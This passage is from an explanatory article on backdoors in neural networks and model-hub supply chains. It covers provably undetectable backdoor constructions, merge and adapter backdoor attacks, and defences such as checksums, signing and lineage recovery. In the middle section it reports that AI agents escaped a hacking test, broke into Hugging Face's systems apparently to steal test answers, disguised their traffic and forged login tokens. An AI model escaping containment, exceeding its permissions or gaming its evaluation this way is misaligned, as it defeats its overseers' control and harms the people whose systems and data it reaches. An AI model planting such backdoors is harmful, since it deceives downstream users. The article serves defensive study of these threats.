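An attacker can add this backdoor to any model. Seeing other people's altered inputs does not help anyone make new ones, and even a tester with the weights cannot find an input on which the altered and original models differ. However, the tester may notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that, given the model, "it may be possible to figure out that it is backdoored". They describe a check that would look more like an ordinary network, but do not prove that it would stay hidden.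 A hub has the weights of every model it stores, so this result does not rule out a detector that examines the weights.

### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The second result does cover testers who have the weights and the training data, but only for a narrow kind of model. In the main example, called random Fourier features, the network has one hidden layer. Honest training fills that layer with random numbers, leaves them fixed and trains only the final weights. Each hidden unit has a random list of numbers, g, and a random offset, b. For an input x it calculates:

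cos(2π(g·x + b))

The model multiplies these results by the final weights, adds them up and answers yes if the total is positive.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret key, s, and chooses every g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then moves each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here is a tiny model with three hidden units and no offsets. The input is (0.1, 0.4) and the key is (1, 1):

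| g | g·s | Final weight | Result for x | Result for x + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.77 | −0.77 |
| (1.9, −0.4) | 1.5 | −1 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| (−0.7, 0.2) | −0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The weighted total is 1.56 for the original input and −1.56 for the altered one, so the answer changes from yes to no. The answer flips for any choice of final weights, unless the original total is very close to zero.

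Anyone could find the key by trial and error if there were only two inputs, but with very many, distinguishing these lists from ordinary random numbers is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The same problems underlie post-quantum cryptography. The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero when its total input is negative.

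The trainer uses the normal algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who ordered a model could supply those numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them, but producing the proof takes much more computation than training the model. This check would not help someone who downloads a finished model from a hub.

This backdoor has weaknesses too. Its key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that people without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better. So the random-feature backdoor may be undetectable without giving its owner any special power.

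### Whether fine-tuning can remove it

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can make a network immune to further training. The theorem applies to networks of threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted total reaches a limit and 0 otherwise. The attacker makes three copies of the network and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit's weights do not alter the vote either. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, so gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves the network unchanged.

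Such a network could not learn a new task, so a developer who tried to fine-tune it would soon notice. The theorem also covers only gradient descent. Adding noise or compressing the model changes many weights at once, so it could affect two copies together.

The signature backdoor poses a more realistic threat to downstream models because it could survive fine-tuning. Like a rare trigger word, a valid signature will almost certainly never appear in the fine-tuning data. If the signature check ends in a threshold or ReLU unit, the gradients inside it are therefore zero, and the rest of the network could learn the new task while the check stayed intact. Whether the random-feature backdoors can also be made to survive training was left open.

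### Extending the proof to more realistic models

For a hub that can read the weights, the 2022 paper rules out a reliable detector only for simple networks with a random hidden layer. It also provides no evidence that attackers use undetectable backdoors. The known attacks on Hugging Face relied on malicious code and chat templates, which are much easier to make.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to neural networks trained by any method, as long as honest publishers also obfuscate their models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are unintelligible. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or training data. The version for language models also needs a way to hide a message in ordinary-looking text, because words have no last digits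 to alter. The researchers call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. Publishers on hubs do not normally obfuscate their weights this way, so an obfuscated model would stand out.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for models closer to those people download. The attack alters a trained image classifier so that its final layers respond to a faint secret pattern, and it hides the change with random noise. The paper proves that distinguishing this model from a copy with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a weak signal that affects a few unknown measurements among many.

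They tested nine combinations of model and image set. These are five of them, with fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images:

| Model and images | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | ASR | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, everyday objects | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| ResNet-18, everyday objects | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
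| ViT, traffic signs | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |
| ConvNet, traffic signs | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |

Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, scored 0.12 on average, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector reached 0.50 on two combinations.

The guarantee is weaker than the 2022 one. It holds as the layers become infinitely wide, and gives no figure for a model of a particular size. The noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the full attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on house numbers by about nine points. A tester who knew the original's accuracy could use that gap to tell the attacked model from one with only noise added. The same test would probably fail on ViT, which lost very little accuracy. The proof also compares the altered model with a noisy copy, not with the untouched original. If the original is public, a hub could see that someone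 had changed the weights, even if it could not tell why.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The network can have many layers, but the first must be random and fixed, and must compress n inputs into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. A tester's advantage is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. For a first layer that compresses a million inputs into 100 numbers, that is about 1%.

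Unlike with the other backdoors, adding the key to an input changes the input considerably but leaves the model's output almost the same, so an attacker could disguise something that the model ought to detect. Clean networks of this type also have pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently without a key.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

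A developer may be able to neutralise a backdoor without first detecting it. The 2022 paper proposed running the model on several slightly noisy copies of each input and averaging the answers. This works if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can make larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop those may make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

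Two of the 2022 researchers worked on a better method with new colleagues. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs for every input near a chosen one, so that all the noisy copies give the wrong result. The new method instead runs the model on random inputs elsewhere and works out the answer from those outputs.

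Suppose the correct answers to a task follow a straight-line relationship. The method picks two random inputs that lie on a line with the input being checked. If the model outputs 110 at a distance of 1 from that input and 120 at a distance of 2, the answer at distance 0 should be 100, whatever the model would output there. The method repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The attacker cannot have corrupted the model's outputs on most of the random inputs, because the model would then have failed an ordinary accuracy test.

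Extending the line also magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the model's answers have to be 20n times as accurate as the final answer, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, an error of 0.001 in the model's answers could become an error of 2 in the final answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula. For some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, they can produce a whole clean model. The proofs assume nothing about the suspect model except its accuracy, but they need the task to have this simple structure. Nobody has shown that writing text or recognising photographs has it, and the researchers describe their evidence as preliminary.

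### Checking each input as it arrives

A developer could also leave the backdoor in the model and try to catch the inputs that trigger it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible, using a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
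3. The attacker makes an altered model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean one on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor".

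The defender relearns the task from examples labelled by the suspect model, using so few that they rarely include an altered answer. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the relearned models, and compares it with the suspect model's answer. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changed one answer in a million, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If the VC dimension is ten million instead, the defender can do little better than guess.

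This defence can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient one exists for any type of model that a program can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender only has to check how many branches the input passes through, because an attacker who changes very few answers must hide the change deep in the tree. But if obfuscation of the kind Kalavasis and colleagues used is possible, no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits of moderate size. In that case, no efficient defence works for all neural networks either, because they can compute the same functions as such circuits.

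Even the positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. A real attacker can pick a specific trigger, such as a company's name, and Christiano and colleagues note that allowing this choice would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to insert.

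## Signatures, checksums and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Even an undetectable backdoor changes the weights, so anyone with a reliable record of the original file can tell that it has changed. Checksums and digital signatures provide such a record. They can detect any alteration, but they cannot show whether the original was safe.

### What a checksum and a signature prove

A checksum is a short code that identifies a file's contents, and SHA-256 is the usual way to calculate one for a model. It produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one letter gives a completely different code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code as an existing one. If a developer recorded a model's checksum in June and gets the same code from a new download in August,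 the two files are identical.

The recorded checksum has to come from a source the attacker could not change. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 checksum of each large file, which helps users spot a damaged download. But an intruder who controlled the hub's servers might be able to replace both the file and the displayed checksum. To guard against that, a developer needs a checksum recorded earlier or published somewhere else, such as on the model maker's website.

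A signature also shows who vouched for the file. The publisher calculates the checksum and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If the publisher keeps the private key away from the hub, an intruder on the hub's servers can alter the weights but cannot sign the altered version with that key. Users still need a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the publisher.

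A signature from the hub itself would prove less. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a software registry's signature on a package shows only that the file matches what someone uploaded. An attacker who uploads a package with a stolen access token gets the same signature as the real author.

Neither method checks what the weights do, so a company that had unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages would still sign it.

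### The July 2026 intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The break-in gave them the server access of an insider, as the 2022 study defined it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). The company was more definite about its own software, which it said it had "verified clean". According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company's longer report of 27 July stated that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

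noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's published packages and container images (ready-to-run software bundles) matched their expected checksums. The agents had gained permission to change source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised commits or branches.

OpenAI gives a slightly different account in its technical report. It says an agent modified a private Hugging Face source repository on 13 July and proposed merging the change, but nobody merged or released it and the branch no longer exists. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face's finding covers only what remained in its code or reached users. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the finding that narrowly, and warns that the absence of an unauthorised release does not mean the agents lacked write access.

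The July 16 disclosure does not explain how Hugging Face checked the models for tampering, and noze's account of the longer report gives only the result. The company could have searched its logs for unexpected changes, or recalculated every stored file's checksum and compared it with the one recorded at upload. Recalculating them all would be a large but feasible job. The hub's GGUF files alone totalled 2.56 petabytes in November. One machine would take about 30 days to process them at one gigabyte a second, and 100 such machines would take about seven hours.

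The agents probably did not alter any models, because they were looking for test answers and had no use for a backdoor. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the longer report, pointed out that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

There are also reasons for caution. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encoding. Outside specialists helped the company investigate, but they had published no findings by mid-August. The incident also provides little evidence of what would have happened if the intruder had wanted to replace weights.

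### What users would have noticed

Suppose an intruder had replaced a popular model's weights with a backdoored version on 12 July. The simplest way would have been to add a new commit. The commit would have appeared in the repository's public history, but many developers would probably have downloaded the new version without reading the history.

A more careful intruder might replace the stored file and leave the history alone. The file would then no longer match the checksum in its commit, so anyone who recalculated the checksum would discover the change. If the intruder also rewrote the recorded checksum, the commit's identifier would change, because Git, the system that records the history, calculates the identifier from the commit's contents. A developer who had noted the old identifier could then spot the mismatch.

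Most users would probably not have noticed a backdoored model, since it can pass ordinary tests. In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, but did not suggest comparing model files with older copies.

Developers who had downloaded a model before 9 July could have made that comparison without the hub's help. If even one user of a popular model found a mismatch, they could warn everyone else. An intruder who altered a model with only a handful of users would be much less likely to be caught.

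The warning might still come late, since the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. At the rate Kellas and colleagues measured in March 2025, users would download repositories with pickle files about 175 million times in that period.

### Fixing a download to one version

Developers can protect themselves from later changes by fixing a download to one version, or "pinning" it. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) distinguishes two levels of protection for software packages, pinning a version number and pinning a checksum. Pinning a version number keeps out new releases, but the files behind that number may still change. PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, lets authors add files to a release for up to 14 days, and GitHub lets them move a version label to different code. Pinning a checksum guards against such changes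 because the installer checks each downloaded file against the recorded checksum before running anything. This works even if someone has hacked the site that hosts the file.

On Hugging Face, a developer can request a particular commit instead of the latest version. This protects against an owner who later turns malicious and against someone who later takes over the owner's account. It protects against a hacked server only if the developer's software recalculates the checksums, because the server could send different files under the same commit identifier. Developers who are unsure whether their software does this can record each file's SHA-256 checksum separately and check downloads against it.

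A developer who pins a model to one version keeps any backdoor already in that version. Pinning also keeps out later corrections, so developers need to review new versions from time to time.

### Who signs models

A signed commit covers the weights indirectly, because it contains the checksum of each large file. Very few Hugging Face repositories had signed commits in 2022. The website can show whether a signature is valid, but a user worried about an intruder at the hub should verify it on their own computer.

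The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that develops security tools for open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. The tool calculates a checksum for every file in a model and signs the complete list, so changing the weights, the chat template or a configuration file invalidates the signature. Publishers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

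Nvidia has signed the models it publishes on its own hub, NGC, since March 2025. That is much easier than signing everything on Hugging Face, because Nvidia controls both the models and the hub. On an open hub, millions of publishers would each have to sign, and users would have to decide which of them to trust.

Several software registries have adopted trusted publishing, which replaces long-lived access tokens with temporary credentials. An automated workflow proves its identity to the registry each time it uploads a package. According to OpenAI, one of the agents in the July intrusion found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Temporary credentials would probably have expired before anyone found them.

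Nesbitt warns that even with trusted publishing, an attacker who compromises the workflow can publish a malicious release. Trusted publishing also makes it easy to attach a signed statement of which source code and workflow produced a package. Such a statement may be less informative for a model, because the weights usually come from a long training run on private machines. If the workflow only uploads the finished file, users cannot learn from the statement what data the model was trained on.

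Signing keys need better protection than ordinary passwords. noze reports that the July agents found a key that Hugging Face used to sign login tokens, then made their own cryptographically valid tokens. If a hub kept a key for signing models in a similar place, an intruder could alter a model and give it a valid signature.

### Reused names and impersonators

An attacker may not need to alter anyone's file if users will download a different one under a familiar-looking name. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. On a standard test of recognising toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. They uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, and the missing "h" would have been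 easy to overlook. Mithril Security had a commercial interest in the demonstration because it was developing a product to trace where models came from.

An attacker can sometimes get a model's exact name, as Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). When an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register the account name and upload a model at the old address. Any program that still requested that address would receive the new owner's file.

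Unit 42 found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services with their own catalogues of models, still offered some models whose owners had deleted their accounts. The team registered the abandoned names and uploaded models containing its own code. When it deployed those models through the catalogues, the code ran on the cloud services' machines. The team also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could take over.

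Open-OSS did not need a stolen account or an abandoned name to publish the fake OpenAI release of May 2026. It could have signed every file with its own key, and the signatures would have been valid. They would have revealed the fraud only to users who checked whether the key belonged to OpenAI.

The protection therefore depends on how the attacker got the file to the user:

| Attack | Would the real publisher's signature stop it? | Would an earlier checksum stop it? |
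|---|---|---|
| Replacing weights on the hub's servers | Yes, if the publisher keeps the key elsewhere | Yes |
| Uploading with a stolen access token | Yes, unless the thief also has the signing key | Yes |
| Registering an abandoned name | Yes, if users know the old owner's key | Yes |
| Imitating a name, as with PoisonGPT and Open-OSS | Only if users insist on the real publisher's key | Rarely, because new users have no earlier copy |
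| Changing one's own model later, as Mir2k did | No | Yes, for the later change |
| Poisoning the data that an honest publisher uses | No | No |

Every "yes" assumes that the user's software checks each file and refuses one that fails. Research on ordinary software suggests that it may not. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular programs for installing software would detect malicious code that a hacked repository had inserted into legitimate packages. Fewer than half used recorded checksums to detect tampering by default, and only two verified every package they downloaded. Signatures were common, but the installers often skipped checking them, left the check unconfigured or had no code for it.

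## How a flaw in one base model reaches its descendants

A signature or checksum covers one exact file, but fine-tuning or compressing a model produces a new file, which may carry a backdoor from the original. Other people may then build on the new version. How far the backdoor can spread depends on how many models descend from the original and how developers made them.

### The size of model families

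Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models, using the parents that publishers had named. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and spans five generations. It contains 146 descendants:

| Descendants of Granite 3.1 | Number |
|---|---|
| Compressed versions of the original | 13 |
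| Fine-tuned versions of the original | 5 |
| Later generations | 128 |

Compression changes each weight only slightly, so the 13 compressed versions would probably keep a backdoor from the original. The 128 later models all descend from two of the fine-tuned versions, so if fine-tuning had removed the backdoor from those two, all 128 would be free of it.

People seldom build on compressed versions of models. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that 99.41% of these versions had no recorded descendants. They also found that half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. A hub that scanned only its most downloaded models could therefore miss some whose flaws would reach many people through their descendants.

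Most fine-tuned models are one step from a base model. Of the 191,072 fine-tuning links that Laufer and colleagues counted, 40,922 (21%) started from a model that someone had already fine-tuned. However, some families are nearly 40 generations deep. Experiments such as those by Hu and colleagues follow a backdoor through one developer's training, so they do not show how much of it would remain after many developers had fine-tuned the model in turn.

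The largest model families are growing quickly. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted just over 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models in mid-2025. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448, compared with 82,506 derived from Google's models. Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama and was gaining about 200 a day.

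Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, according to Fortune (2026). The total depends on what counts as a derivative. In mid-2025, over 200,000 repositories had a Qwen tag, but many did not name a Qwen model as their base.

A single flaw would usually reach fewer models than any of these totals. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, and a backdoor in one would normally affect only the models built on it. If the 151,448 descendants were split evenly, each Qwen model would have about 330, although the popular ones must have far more.

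### Merging

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model without further training. The simplest method calculates how each version's weights differ from the base and adds a share of each difference:

merged = base + a₁ × (model₁ − base) + a₂ × (model₂ − base) + …

Merging models can dilute a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight, which the attacker raised from 1.00 to 1.30. If a user merges the altered model with two clean ones in equal shares, the merged weight is 1.10, which may be too low for the backdoor to work.

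Merging fine-tuned models does not dilute a backdoor in their shared base. If a backdoored weight is 1.30 in the base and fine-tuning does not change it, each model's difference from the base is zero for that weight, so the merged weight is still 1.30.

Attackers can also prepare a fine-tuned model to withstand merging. *BadMerging* (2024) showed that one backdoored model could compromise a whole merged model. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, developed an attack for large language models, which strengthens the backdoor in advance while trying to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. In the main test, they merged a backdoored version of Llama-3-8B with two clean versions. The attacker's version specialised in recognising whether two sentences mean the same:

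| Attack | ASR before merging | ASR after merging | Accuracy on the attacker's task after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 77.8% |
| Ordinary backdoor, as in *BadNets* | 100% | 0% | 68.2% |
| *BadMerging* | 0% | 0% | 67.0% |
| LoBAM, strong version | 100% | 100% | 50.6% |
| *Merge Hijacking* | 100% | 100% | 74.4% |

BadMerging and LoBAM were at a disadvantage because they were designed for image models. LoBAM's backdoor survived, but the model the attacker would have to publish scored zero on its own task, so few people would choose it.

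The new attack's success rate stayed at 100% when the researchers merged up to six models with the simplest method, and was between 91.8% and 96.8% with three other methods. A user could weaken the attack by giving the suspect model a very small share of the merge, but the merged model then lost most of the ability the user wanted from it.

Defences applied after merging did not help much either. Fine-tuning the merged model on 300 clean examples left the attack success rate at 100%, and pruning it as well did not lower the rate. Rewording each input with another language model reduced the rate to between 38% and 45%, because this often removed the trigger.

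### Shared adapters

Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often add one to a model after only a quick check, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). The paper shows that an attacker can reliably backdoor an adapter by poisoning its training data. *LoRATK* (2024), originally called *LoRA-as-an-Attack*, had already warned about this. It also tested merging a backdoored programming adapter with a clean mathematics one.

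Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the models in their merging experiments with adapters, so their results are also relevant to adapters. How often their attack worked after merging depended on the trigger. A rare word worked every time, a whole sentence about 87% of the time, and a special character only 53% to 56% of the time.

A user who keeps a backdoored adapter as a separate file can remove the backdoor by removing the adapter. But many people merge the adapter into the base model and publish the result as a complete model, so later users receive the backdoor without seeing that an adapter was ever used. An adapter fits only models with matching dimensions, so a backdoored one can't spread freely between model families.

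### Training on another model's outputs

Developers can also train a model to imitate another model's outputs, a method called distillation. The new model receives none of the original's weights, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that it can still pick up the original's traits.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The second model sometimes showed a preference for cats too, and its replies included phrases such as "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model with seven billion weights.

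One model passed its traits to another mainly when both had the same base. A model with two weights can illustrate why. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. Both weights are 1 in the base, and a preference for cats raises the second to 2. When both inputs are 1, the altered model outputs 3 and an unaltered copy of the base outputs 2. Training the copy to output 3 raises both its weights, so the second moves towards 2 and the copy acquires some of the preference. In a model with a different base, the second weight may have nothing to do with cats.

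This experiment does not show that a backdoor would spread the same way. The preference came from an instruction and was always active. A model with a rare trigger would openly show the attacker's behaviour only if the prompts used to collect its outputs contained that trigger. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with adapters, and if that is right, retraining all the weights might prevent it.

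### From the laboratory to real hubs

The experiments on merging, adapters and imitation all took place in laboratories. On real hubs, attacks have spread through plain copying, as with timdedid's model on Ollama and the re-uploaded cryptocurrency miner. Neither case shows that an attack survived fine-tuning or merging.

The fine-tuned models that Nguyen and colleagues traced to flagged originals are not clear examples either, because they may not have kept whatever the scanner flagged. The Qwen family tree is even weaker evidence, because it shows only how many models a flaw might reach if one existed and survived.

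Removing a malicious model from a hub does not remove the models built on it. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models that others had used as a source, of which 1,612 were no longer on the hub. The deletion of one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, left 3,038 broken references. Whether an owner deletes a model for legal, commercial or security reasons, someone who follows the link from a derived model may find a missing page instead of a warning. The hub can still use the broken references to identify models made from the deleted one.

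### What the lineage records leave out

Hugging Face records a model's parent in a field called base_model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that the field is optional and that the hub does not verify it. Fewer than 30% of models named a parent when Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues checked in 2025. Some of the others had no parent because they had been trained from scratch.

Model cards, the written descriptions published with models, get less detailed with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models had cards with automatically generated text.

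Publishers can also hide where a model came from. In June 2024, other developers showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Before then, anyone tracing a flaw in the MiniCPM model to its descendants would probably have missed Llama3-V.

### Recovering a family from its weights

Researchers can often reconstruct the missing links, because fine-tuned models stay close to their parents. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, presented a method called MoTHer, which works in three steps:

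1. It measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models. A parent and child are usually closer than more distant relatives.
2. It estimates which model of a pair came first from the number of extreme weights, which tends to fall during fine-tuning.
3. It finds the family tree that best fits both measurements.

The second step uses kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outlying values in a set are. If μ is the average weight, then:

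kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ ÷ (average of (w − μ)²)²

The weights −3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3 have a kurtosis of 3. If fine-tuning changed them to −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the kurtosis would fall to about 2. MoTHer would label the model with the higher kurtosis as the parent.

MoTHer placed 83% to 100% of links correctly in four groups of models that the researchers had trained themselves. It did much worse on real families from Hugging Face, which contain exact copies, compressed versions and merged models. The 2025 study tested a new method on the same families:

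| Family | Links correct, MoTHer | Links correct, 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.3% | 80.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.5% | 85.1% |

The new method assumes that nobody has built other models on copies or compressed versions. It also uses upload dates to tell parent from child, since the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of recorded pairs. For merged models, it takes the parents from the published description when there is one.

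Another way to tell parent from child is to bring in a third model from the same family. Suppose a parent's two weights are (0, 0), and its children have (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are 90 degrees apart. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are only 45 degrees apart, because both lead back towards the parent. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, used this difference to identify the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models. They had to know already that the models were related, and they checked their answers against the parentage that publishers had declared.

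Bin Adil and Aamir made a tool that a hub could use more easily. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 known base models. In a small test it found the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. A scan takes about two minutes, so checking all 3.27 million models on Hugging Face would take 100 machines about 45 days.

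Given a list of possible parents, the tool can also estimate each parent's share of a merged model. For one model whose maker combined three parents in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It cannot trace distilled models, and someone who deliberately rearranges a model's weights can defeat most of the tool's checks.

### Whom a hub could warn

To send a warning, a hub only needs to know that a model belongs to the affected family, which is easier to establish than its exact parent. Li and colleagues tried an existing test that compares models' outputs. It recognised 146 of 160 derived models and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that detection rate, a hub could find about 910 descendants of a base model with 1,000, including ones whose publishers had named no parent.

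The hub could not find every descendant of the flawed model. Companies keep many fine-tuned models private, and others are on different sites or already inside products. Any search based on weights would miss distilled models. The hub could ask the owners of the models it found to warn their own users, but some owners would probably not respond.

Bin Adil and Aamir set their tool to avoid false accusations even if it misses some relationships, which makes sense in a dispute over who copied whom. Security warnings should instead err towards false alarms, because a developer who receives an unnecessary warning loses some time on testing, while one who receives no warning may keep using a backdoored model.

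A descendant of a flawed model may not have inherited the flaw. If someone has found the trigger, the hub could test it on each suspected descendant and tell the owner whether the backdoor still works. Doing this before publishing the trigger would be safer, because anyone who knew the trigger could use it against the models that were still affected.
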